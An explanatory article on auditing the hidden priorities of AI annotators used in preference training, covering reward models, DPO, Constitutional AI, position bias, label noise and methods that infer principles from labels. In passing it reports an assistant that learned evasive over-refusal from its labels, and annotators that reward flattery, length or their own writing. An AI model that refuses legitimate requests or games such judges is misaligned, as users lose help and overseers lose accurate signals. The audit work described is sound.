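# Recovering the implicit values of AI annotators from the preferences they label

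## What an AI annotator's label records

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to behave like a useful assistant. Much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Annotators used to be paid human workers, but now they are often other language models, called AI annotators, which cost a cent or two per comparison.

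Each comparison yields a preference pair, which is a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the preferred response but not the reason for the choice. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) uses the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating, and names three principles that an annotator might apply to the answers: be accurate, refer the user to an expert, and reduce the user's anxiety. Suppose one response explains that these symptoms usually have a treatable cause and that a doctor can look for it, while the other announces a brain tumor and recommends herbal tea. An annotator would mark the first as preferred whether it weighed only accuracy, only referral or only reassurance.

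Other pairs are more informative. One of the responses that Buyl and colleagues imagine sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumors, while another assures the user that they are certainly healthy and need rest. An annotator that puts referral first would label this pair differently from one that puts reassurance first. But the label still wouldn't distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for referral, since both count against telling a stranger that nothing is wrong. Separating them takes many pairs that combine these qualities in different ways.

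An annotator's implicit values are the priorities that best predict its labels, whether or not anyone told it to apply them. The term describes only behavior, not inner states. For example, if a large weight on length best predicts an annotator's choices, then length is one of its implicit values, even if its instructions never mention length.

Human labels also record a choice without the reason for it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant that often refused to answer controversial questions and could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. The paper traces this habit to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. The assistant learned to be evasive because evasiveness predicted the labels, even though it was never a goal of the project.

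### From labels to a trained model

Most methods for training on preference pairs start from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns two hidden quality scores into the probability of a choice. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The probability that the annotator prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

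where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the consequence: adding any amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Labels therefore cannot reveal whether the annotator's standards rated both responses as excellent or both as poor.

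Developers can estimate the scores with a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. They fit it by minimizing the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

with A now standing for the preferred response and B for the rejected one. The loss is large when the reward model ranks a pair the wrong way round. Once fitted, the reward model can score any new response without the annotator.

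Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the model that will eventually answer users. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this process can push the policy toward strange text on which the reward model's scores mean little, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity to maximize is

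average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved, and β sets the price of moving. The best policy under this objective has an exact form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

From that form, an auditor can see how a weak preference in the labels can become a strong one in the model. Suppose two responses score one point apart, so the annotator prefers the better one only 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by about 7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Real training stops short of the exact optimum, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

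Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the best policy so that it expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, then put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where the awkward rescaling term cancels. The loss for one pair becomes

−log σ(β log[π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)] − β log[π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)]),

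where π is the policy and π_ref the starting model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly. Neither route has any input for the annotator's reason. If the preferred responses in a dataset are both more accurate and longer, training can reinforce both qualities.

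### Constitutional AI and the move to AI labels

In 2022, Bai and colleagues replaced human labels of harmlessness with machine labels. To train an assistant that was harmless without being evasive, they wrote a short constitution of 16 principles about harm. In the first stage of training, a model criticized and revised its own answers using these principles, and the team fine-tuned a model on the revisions. The second stage produced preference labels. An annotator model received a conversation, one principle and two candidate responses marked (A) and (B), and the team read off the probability it assigned to each letter. One principle began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?"

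The team drew one principle at random for each comparison. Across 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, each principle was therefore used for roughly 11,400 labels, and no prompt ranked one principle above another. Where two principles favored different responses, the label could depend on which was drawn, so some of the apparent noise an auditor finds in such labels comes from this random selection. Bai and colleagues found that mixing principles gave a more robust reward model than using only one.

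The strength of a label can also be an artifact of how it was produced. When the annotator reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities moved close to 0% or 100%. The team clamped them to between 40% and 60% because policies trained on the clamped labels behaved better. These probabilities therefore don't measure the annotator's conviction.

The team combined the machine labels with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and used that model for reinforcement learning. They called the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In blind ratings, crowdworkers judged the new models more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels.

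Later versions of RLAIF dropped the elaborate first stage and had an off-the-shelf model label pairs directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that preferences in such data trace back to the model that labeled the pairs, and no longer to a sample of people.

### How common AI labels are now

Low price explains much of the spread of AI annotation. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that a human preference example costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in an earlier project. A synthetic example cost them one cent for helpfulness and two for summarization, including the cost of generating the conversation. On helpfulness, models trained on synthetic data gained most of their improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result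 for two of the three models tested. On summarization, human data never caught up. The judge that scored the models was also an AI, so these results call for some caution. However, on a sample of 50 helpfulness comparisons, the judge agreed with two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 80% of the time.

Quality was the other obstacle until models improved. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert dates the change to models of GPT-4's class, since earlier ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were too unreliable to supervise others. Developers now commonly use AI labels for volume and send hard or sensitive cases to people, according to a chapter summary from Manning, the publisher of Lambert's textbook. The same summary describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic data as the reverse. This contrast is rough,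 as the evasive assistant shows, but AI labels do need their own kind of audit, because the scattered errors of many workers partly cancel while one model's bias recurs in every label it writes. The annotator that Banerjee and colleagues used voted 32 times on each pair, and on helpfulness about 92% of its votes matched its own majority, but this consistency is not evidence that the majority was right.

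Many preference datasets are private, so open releases give the clearest view of current practice. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) examines five widely used open datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. TuluDPO contains 272,898 pairs and combines more than seven earlier collections, including UltraFeedback, so a single dataset may mix the priorities of several annotators.

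Some preference pairs record no judgment. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes Dolci Instruct DPO, a dataset with 259,922 prompts. A GPT model judged the responses for part of the dataset. For another part, the developers labeled a large model's answer as preferred and a small model's as rejected, without comparing the two. An audit that treated those pairs as an annotator's choices would recover the differences between a large and a small model.

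Even the judged pairs in Dolci may reveal little about the annotator's priorities. The developers found that training improved when the gap in quality was wide, so they included responses from weak models and picked the worst response as the rejected one. Wide gaps also make it more likely that every quality favors the same response, as in the first health example, which makes it hard to tell which quality the annotator prioritizes. During reinforcement learning, the Olmo team also had a model score open-ended chat answers directly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those scores let AI preferences shape the policy without a fixed set of pairs that an auditor could collect beforehand.

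### Why instructions do not settle the matter

The annotator's written principles don't settle every choice, so reading them can't replace inferring its values from its labels. Sometimes the principles conflict. Buyl and colleagues give the example of a choice between advising an aspirin and advising a visit to the doctor, where a principle of helpfulness favors the first and a principle of referral favors the second. On other pairs, no principle favors either response. Buyl and colleagues measured how often each situation occurs. In both, the annotator must still choose, and something other than the written principles determines its choice.

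Annotators can also fail to follow clear principles. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reversed a set of human preference labels and gave two models written principles that described the reversed choices. GPT-3.5-Turbo reproduced those choices no better than chance. GPT-4o agreed with 66% of them, compared with 27% when it had no principles. Both models are old, and the principles summarized the labels imperfectly, so GPT-4o's disagreement with the remaining third is not due to resistance to the principles alone. Still, the two models gave quite different labels when they had the same principles.

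*Why Does RLAIF Work At All?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of where the annotator's own contribution comes from. It tries to explain how a model can become safer by training on its own judgments, even though no new information enters. Young's latent value hypothesis is that pretraining encodes human values in the model's internal representations, that ordinary text generation makes little use of these values, and that a constitution in the prompt leads the model to apply them when comparing responses.

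In this argument, a vector h represents each prompt and response, and three things are assumed to depend linearly on h. The true safety of a response is h·v plus noise, for a direction v. The model's default tendency to write the response depends on h·w. An annotator under constitution c prefers A to B with probability σ((h_A − h_B)·v_c), which is the Bradley-Terry model with h·v_c as the reward. DPO on these labels moves the generation direction from w to w + v_c/β. For small shifts, this changes expected safety by (1/β)(Σv_c)·v, where Σ is the covariance of the representations under the starting model. Training improves expected safety exactly when that product is positive, which is roughly when the direction v_c that the constitution activates points the same way as v.

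In Young's two-dimensional illustration, v is (1, 0) and the default direction w is (0.1, 0.995), so the safety component of w is only 0.1. A good constitution activates (0.95, 0.31), and after training with β = 1 and rescaling to unit length, the safety component rises to about 0.63. A constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) instead lowers it from 0.1 to about −0.40. Young warns that such a constitution need not look malicious, since even an instruction to avoid being "preachy" might have this effect. No constitution can elicit values that the representations don't encode.

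The paper offers no new experiments and assumes that prompts select directions without explaining how. Young also concedes that the model does not hold for qualities such as formality or detail, where the best amount is in the middle. The distinction between c and v_c is the useful part for an auditor. Developers write c, but the labels depend on v_c, and the theory gives no way to calculate one from the other. On a related point, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that preference training does not readily remove such biases. The labels remain the most direct evidence of what the annotator applied.

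An audit infers the annotator's values from those labels. The auditor first sets aside pairs that no annotator judged and checks whether the order of the responses affected the choice. A model other than the annotator then proposes written principles that might explain the choices, and a statistical fit gives each attribute, such as accuracy or warmth, a priority weight. The auditor tests whether the principles and weights predict labels held back from the fitting, and compares those that do with the annotator's instructions. Further tests measure whether the annotator favors its own writing and how strongly length, formatting and flattery affect its choices. The auditor then examines a model trained on the labels to find out which biases it acquired, including traits that aren't visible in the data. Finally, the auditor corrects the labels or the reward and tests again.

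## Preparing the labels for an audit

What an audit can find depends on how someone built the dataset. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write the process as a product of three probabilities. For a prompt p, responses A and B, and a label y,

P(p, A, B, y) = P(p) × P(A, B | p) × P(y | A, B, p).

A person or a program supplies the prompt, one or more models write the responses, and the annotator then chooses among them. The prompt and responses determine the annotator's options, and only its choice is evidence about the annotator.

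Movva and colleagues distinguish a dataset's measurable preferences, which are the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, which are the differences that predict the label. If the responses in every pair are either both secular or both religious, an auditor can't detect the annotator's preference between the two from the labels, even if it is strong. Measurable preferences don't depend on the labels, so an auditor can check for them before paying for any annotation.

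### What the pairs can measure

Two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and Community Alignment, show that the way responses are generated affects which differences annotators can choose between. Both projects asked annotators to start conversations about values. Movva and colleagues extracted the main differences between paired responses with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks text representations into readable features. In PRISM, which samples responses from 21 language models, the responses differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. On abortion, for example, one response might give substantive information while the other declined to answer. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses to each prompt, following an instruction to express diverse values. Those responses were fairly similar in style but differed in content. For example, one might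 offer practical steps while another gave advice about mindset, or one might be optimistic while another was critical.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, explains why one model can offer a wider choice of values than 21. The team surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave 21 models the same everyday prompts. People's preferences varied widely, but in English nearly all the models leaned toward secular values and self-expression. When a model produced four responses by ordinary sampling, on average only 15% of the sets included a response that reflected traditional values, and 30% included one that reflected survival values, which stress economic and physical security. When the team instead asked for all four responses at once, with the instruction to "represent diverse values," these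 figures rose to 60% and 53%. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help. An AI judge classified the responses and was 80% to 91% accurate on examples whose values the team already knew, so the exact percentages are less certain than the size of the change.

The prompts also affect what a label appears to express. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 percentage points lower, after controlling for length. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political center or on the left. Movva and colleagues also warn that a feature can correlate with the choice without causing it. An auditor should therefore read a sample of the pairs behind any surprising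 preference before naming it.

### When two qualities occur together

An auditor can't separate the effects of two qualities that always occur together, even if both vary across the dataset and no matter how much data there is. If they usually occur together, the auditor needs many more pairs for a reliable answer. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) frames this as a requirement from causal inference, which it calls latent positivity. Every combination of the qualities that influence a choice must have some chance of appearing in the data.

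Suppose an annotator always picks the more accurate of two responses. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, the more accurate response is also the longer one in 800.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Picks the more accurate response | Picks the longer response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More accurate response is longer | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| More accurate response is shorter | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) | 800 (80%) |

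An auditor who recorded only length would find that the annotator picks the longer response 80% of the time and might wrongly report a strong bias toward length. A second annotator that chose only by length would give the same labels on the 800 pairs in the first row, so only the 200 pairs in the second row can distinguish the two annotators.

Now suppose a smaller dataset contains only 20 pairs in which the more accurate response is shorter, and another annotator picks the longer response in 12 of them. That is 60%, but the 95% interval (by Wilson's method) runs from about 39% to 78%, so the annotator might usually favor either accuracy or length. With 200 such pairs and the same 60%, the interval would narrow to between 53% and 67%, enough to conclude that the annotator chooses length over accuracy more often than not when the two conflict. Adding thousands of pairs in which the more accurate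 response is also longer would not narrow the interval.

Before fitting a model, the auditor should take every two attributes of interest, such as accuracy and length, and count the pairs of answers in which they favor different answers. If there are too few, the auditor should write new pairs, for example by shortening accurate answers and padding inaccurate ones, and have the same annotator label them. If the developer has retired the annotator, the audit should report that the two attributes can't be separated.

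Questions with a correct answer create a similar problem. Correctness may decide most of their labels, but the text representations that many methods rely on are unlikely to encode whether a proof or a program works. In a statistical fit, the effect of correctness could then appear as a preference for something that tends to accompany correct answers, such as a longer derivation. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other such questions from the seven datasets they studied, and kept the ambiguous cases. An auditor can still score the removed pairs against the known answers to measure directly how often the annotator prefers the correct response.

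### Showing each pair in both orders

Many annotators favor whichever response is in a certain position. To detect this, the auditor shows every pair twice, with the responses swapped the second time. An annotator that chooses based only on content will pick the same response both times.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) applies this test to 21 models. It measures position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of choices that went to the first position. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so bias can differ widely even within one model family. Among the 16 models also tested for consistency, the median model changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of pairs from MT-Bench, a set of general chat comparisons, and on 17% from JudgeBench,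 which has harder questions with correct answers. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning where models had it, so annotators that reason first may behave differently.

An auditor has to measure position bias on the pairs under audit, because results from one task don't carry over to another. Norman and colleagues found a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. On a dataset of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 cases in which the order affected that model's answer. In both orders, the model chose the second response in 794 of these cases and the first in only one. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, found an average swap error of 31% across eight models, with none below 24%.

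One way to handle pairs whose label flips is to drop them. But flips are more likely when two responses are close, and close pairs include many in which two priorities pull in opposite directions, so dropping them can discard the best evidence. The alternative is to keep both labels and estimate the effect of order. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, the Bradley-Terry model can take display order as an extra variable. Write d for the difference in score between A and B, and b for the advantage of being shown first. Then

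P(A preferred, A shown first) = σ(d + b)
P(A preferred, A shown second) = σ(d − b).

Suppose the annotator picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The corresponding log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is d = 1.30, which means the annotator would prefer A about 79% of the time if order had no effect. Half their difference is b = 0.90, which means it would pick the first of two equally good responses about 71% of the time.

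### Repeating some labels

An annotator can also give different answers to the same question. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to compare the same pair of responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the votes went against the model's own majority. At that rate, even a perfect description of an annotator's priorities would predict only about 86% of its single labels. An auditor who doesn't know this figure may look for missing principles to explain random variation.

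The noise was uneven, with flip rates averaging 2.9% on 14 of the questions and 23.6% on the other 15. A majority of three votes matched the 50-vote verdict about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. It therefore makes sense to label a sample of pairs a few times each, then repeat the pairs whose labels are inconsistent. Yagubyan's figures come from a small set of deliberately close pairs and two older models, so they are a poor guide to the noise in another dataset, but the method is easy to apply to one.

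The repeats should use the original prompt and settings. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's output. Setting it to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that grade essays, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats to temperature, but the models' average severity hardly changed with the setting. Repeating the labeling at temperature zero would therefore understate the noise in labels that a developer collected at a higher temperature, and it would not remove the bias.

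Repeating each comparison cannot replace swapping the order of the options. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues, but its test-retest reliability was 0.992 because it gave nearly the same answers every time, including the biased ones. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeats as well as the swap.

Another check is to give the annotator two identical responses, where any preference must be an error. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, tried this on 102 items and found no such preferences in any of their four main test conditions. However, an annotator that calls everything a tie would also pass this check, and the same setups did not meet the stricter of two criteria for reliably picking the better of two different responses.

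### Contradictions that averaging does not remove

Fitting one set of priorities to an annotator assumes that it has only one. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption without human labels in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had 13 models compare every pair in both orders. They counted how many judgments would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For example, no ranking fits a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

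Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 models, contradicted itself on 7% of pairs after the two answers were swapped, when the answers came from six models of different strength. When all six answers came from the same model, it contradicted itself on 25%. This is closer to RLAIF, where the candidates often come from a single policy. Feng and colleagues suspected that the models were changing their criteria from pair to pair. When they had a model write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair, these contradictions fell by 16%. Shifting criteria therefore probably explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained. A single weight for accuracy or warmth may then be an average over criteria that vary with the responses being compared.

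More recent models have a related problem. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. One type of question asked for the most that the person would pay for an item. Another asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make two offers equally attractive. If a model answers the first question with $400 for one flight and $450 for another, and both flights have the same price, its answer to the second should be $50. The researchers averaged 15 answers to each question, tested whether any set of dollar values could fit all the averages, and rejected that possibility for all six models. Switching from one type of question to the other reversed the preferred offer in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons,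 depending on the model.

The percentages come from dollar valuations, not labels on pairs of responses, so they don't apply directly to an AI annotator. They still give a reason to audit each format separately, because priorities recovered from an annotator's pairwise choices may not describe how the same model scores single responses. This matters for training runs that use both formats, as Olmo's did.

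### Labels from people and from other models

The annotator's labels alone can't show which of its preferences are unusual. If it favors the more cautious response in 70% of pairs, perhaps the cautious responses in that dataset are simply better. Labels from other models and from people on the same pairs help distinguish the annotator's preferences from differences in response quality. Labels from other models are cheap, but those models may share the annotator's biases. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, collected both kinds of label for 720 pairs and found that models tended to agree with each other more than people did, and that very few pairs were ambiguous for everyone. Models may therefore agree on a pair that divides people, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

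Comparisons between annotators should allow for chance. Cohen's kappa does so with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which gives 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Yagubyan's two models reached the same majority verdict on 76% of questions, for a kappa of only 0.51. The people in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study chose the same option 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40 (in a version that counts opposite choices as worse than a choice against a tie).

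Human labels are also an imperfect standard, because people can rate the same item inconsistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined people's ratings on scales of up to 100 points. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among nearly identical items that the same person rated more than once in PRISM, 19.9% received scores at least 15 points apart. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the figure for similar prompts was 35.7%, but some of those prompts differed in meaning. Where only the wording differed, about 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart.

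These errors can bias the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators also gave lower harm ratings, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If an AI annotator appears stricter about harm than people, part of the gap could come from careless or undecided human raters. The auditor should run the swap and repeat checks on a sample of the human labels too, and count a difference between the AI annotator and people as a finding only where it exceeds the noise in both sets of labels.

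## Inferring written principles from the labels

Once an auditor knows which differences the pairs contain and how noisy the labels are, they can put the annotator's priorities into words. One way is to test each attribute on a fixed list, such as politeness or factual accuracy, against the labels. This makes annotators easy to compare, but it misses any priority that isn't on the list. Another way is to show labeled pairs to an auditing model and have it propose principles that might explain the choices. This can find priorities nobody thought to list, but the results vary from run to run.

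### Testing attributes chosen in advance

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, built an early list of this kind. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on human values and grouped the values into seven categories, including information seeking, duty and accountability, and justice and rights. Five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 texts from an Anthropic preference dataset, and the team trained a classifier on these labels. People checked 500 of the classifier's outputs and found 84% correct. Information seeking accounted for 37% of the hand-labeled texts, and justice and rights for 3%.

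These shares describe what the texts contain, not what the annotator preferred. Obi and colleagues classified the rejected responses in the Anthropic dataset along with the preferred ones. In two other datasets, they joined each question to a single answer. If users mostly ask for information, information seeking will probably dominate the results whichever response the annotator picks. An audit has to compare the preferred response with the rejected one.

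Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, make that comparison for every pair. Their open-source toolkit gives an auditing model two responses and a list of attributes, which the paper calls personality traits. For each attribute, the auditing model says which response shows more of it, or that the attribute applies to both or neither. It doesn't see which response the annotator preferred. The default list has 40 attributes, covering format, tone, engagement and sycophancy, safety, and reasoning. The toolkit then compares the auditing model's answers with the preference labels, using three numbers:

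relevance = pairs where the auditing model picks one response / all pairs

κ = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

strength = κ × relevance

Accuracy is the share of relevant pairs in which the annotator preferred the response that shows more of the attribute. The second formula is Cohen's kappa with chance agreement fixed at 50%.

Suppose an auditor tests politeness on 1,000 pairs. The auditing model finds a difference in politeness in 400 of them, so relevance is 40%. The annotator preferred the more polite response in 280 of those 400 (70%), so kappa is 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4. Strength is relevance times kappa, or 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Subtracting the 120 disagreements from the 280 agreements and dividing by 1,000 gives the same result. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the annotator tends to reject the attribute.

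Fixing chance agreement at 50% matters when a dataset stores the preferred response in one position more often than the other. In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, 77% of the preference labels pick the response stored second. The usual kappa formula would treat this imbalance as a source of chance agreement, even though the auditing model sees the responses in random order. That formula would shrink the strength for conciseness from −0.29 to −0.06.

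Strength gives most weight to attributes that come up often, so it can hide a serious preference about a rare one. Findeis and colleagues analyzed 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. Structured formatting was relevant to 7,082 of them and had a strength of 0.17. Offensiveness was relevant to only 70 and had a strength of 0.005, but its kappa was 0.74, meaning voters picked the more offensive response in about 87% of those 70 pairs. A safety audit should therefore report kappa and relevance separately and include a reading of the rare pairs.

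### What the labels of experts, non-experts and an AI reward

In MultiPref, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labeled every pair, so the same attributes can be tested on all of them. These are the strengths for the five attributes on which the annotators differed most, with one figure for each set of human labels:

| Attribute | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
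| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |

All the annotators' preferences were in the same direction, but the experts' were the weakest and GPT-4-Turbo's were generally the strongest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI may follow simpler rules of thumb, which the listed attributes capture more directly.

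Random noise in the human labels could produce much of the same pattern. If a share e of an annotator's labels flips at random, every strength is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Flipping 10% of GPT-4-Turbo's labels would lower its strength for verbosity from 0.38 to about 0.30 and for structured formatting from 0.29 to 0.23, close to the experts' values. Its strength for formal language would fall only to about 0.14, still above the experts' 0.10 and 0.11. The preference for formality is therefore the best candidate for a real difference in priorities. Having each annotator label some comparisons twice would help to distinguish noise from real differences.

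Correlated attributes are a problem here too. In the Chatbot Arena data, the responses that the auditing model rated as more factually correct also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident. Separating the effects of these attributes requires fitting them jointly, which the next section covers.

### How reliable the auditing model is

All these results depend on how the auditing model reads each attribute. To test the models' readings, two members of the *Feedback Forensics* team labeled ten attributes on 101 Chatbot Arena pairs without seeing the models' answers. They decided whether each attribute was relevant and, if so, which response showed more of it. The table gives the models' agreement with the combined human labels, averaged over the ten attributes. In the repeated setup, the team prompted the model several times and counted an answer only if it was the same every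 time.

| Compared with the human labels | Same view of relevance | Same choice of response |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated | 71% | 88% |
| GPT-5-mini, repeated | 78% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated | 80% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked once | 80% | 88% |
| The two people with each other | 82% | 88% |

In most of their experiments, Findeis and colleagues ran each prompt only once on Gemini 2.5 Flash, because repeating the prompts cost three times as much. On average, the model's choices matched those of two people about as well as the two people's choices matched each other. But on factual correctness, the model agreed with them only 64% of the time, while they agreed with each other 90% of the time. An auditor who wants to know whether an annotator rewards accuracy should therefore use questions with known answers or have people check the facts.

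Relevance was also hard to judge. The two people often disagreed on whether politeness or confidence was relevant to a pair, with kappas of only 0.09 and 0.10. Because strength is kappa times relevance, a model that marks an attribute as relevant too often or too rarely will distort the strength even if it always picks the right response.

The paper also compares two auditing models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged the 40 attributes on 4,971 comparisons between GPT-4o and ten newer models. Strength here measured how much an attribute distinguished each newer model from GPT-4o, but the auditing models had the same task as before. Where both found a significant effect, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time.

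The auditing models agreed less on the strength of a preference than on its direction. Gemini gave GPT-5.1-Chat a strength of 0.03 for casual language, while Claude gave it 0.63. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they disagreed even on the direction for politeness, which Gemini scored at 0.47 and Claude at −0.22. Switching the auditing model typically changed the difference between two model families on a single attribute by about 0.1, and in one case by 0.54.

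When an auditor compares several annotators on the same pairs, the auditing model's mistakes affect the results for all of them, so some of the error cancels. It may not cancel if the AI annotator makes the same mistakes. For example, if both models rate confident responses as more accurate than they are, the annotator will appear to reward accuracy more than it does. An auditor should choose an auditing model from a different family than the annotator, and repeat the important results with a second auditing model.

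### Having a model propose the principles

Much the same team had earlier developed Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), which searches for principles without a fixed list. It reverses Constitutional AI by starting from labels and looking for a constitution that would reproduce them. Formally, it looks for the constitution c that solves

maximize agreement(p, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c,

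where p is the original set of labels and p_M(c) is the set that a language model M produces when told to follow c. Agreement is the percentage of labels that match.

Nobody can try every possible constitution, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the best one in five steps:

1. **Generate.** The auditing model sees one pair and its label, and suggests short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output." By default it does this with two different prompts. One of them says that the annotator was looking for bad responses, because a single prompt often failed to produce both flattering and unflattering explanations.
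2. **Cluster.** An algorithm called k-means groups principles with similar meanings.
3. **Subsample.** The method keeps one random principle from each cluster.
4. **Test.** The auditing model applies each remaining principle to the pairs without seeing the labels. It answers that the principle favors the first response, favors the second or is not relevant.
5. **Filter.** The method drops principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs or that don't help to predict the labels. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

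The last step gives the same order as ranking by strength, which is the same difference divided by the number of pairs. Testing and filtering are the steps that matter most. When the team replaced them with a random selection of principles, agreement fell on all four datasets they tried, in one case from 87% to 52%.

The 10% floor removes narrow principles that may not generalize, but it also removes rare priorities. Offensiveness, which was relevant to 0.7% of the Chatbot Arena comparisons, would not have passed. An auditor looking for rare but serious priorities should lower the floor and use more pairs. With a 1% floor, it takes 10,000 pairs to guarantee that every surviving principle is relevant to at least 100 of them.

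A principle can also match the labels by chance. The auditing model will produce an explanation for any label, even a random one. Suppose 400 candidate principles have nothing to do with the annotator's choices, and each is relevant to 100 pairs. About 11 of them would still match the labels at least 60% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to test the selected principles on pairs that were not used to select them.

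### Recovering rules that the researchers already knew

Findeis and colleagues first tried ICAI on labels that they had produced from known rules. They built three datasets of 30 pairs, with three rules each and ten pairs per rule. The rules for one dataset concerned arbitrary preferences about pets, colors and ice cream, such as cats over dogs. Another dataset rewarded truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo then tried to reproduce the labels, both with and without the recovered constitution:

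| Rules behind the labels | Agreement without constitution | Agreement with constitution |
|---|---:|---:|
| Arbitrary preferences | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |

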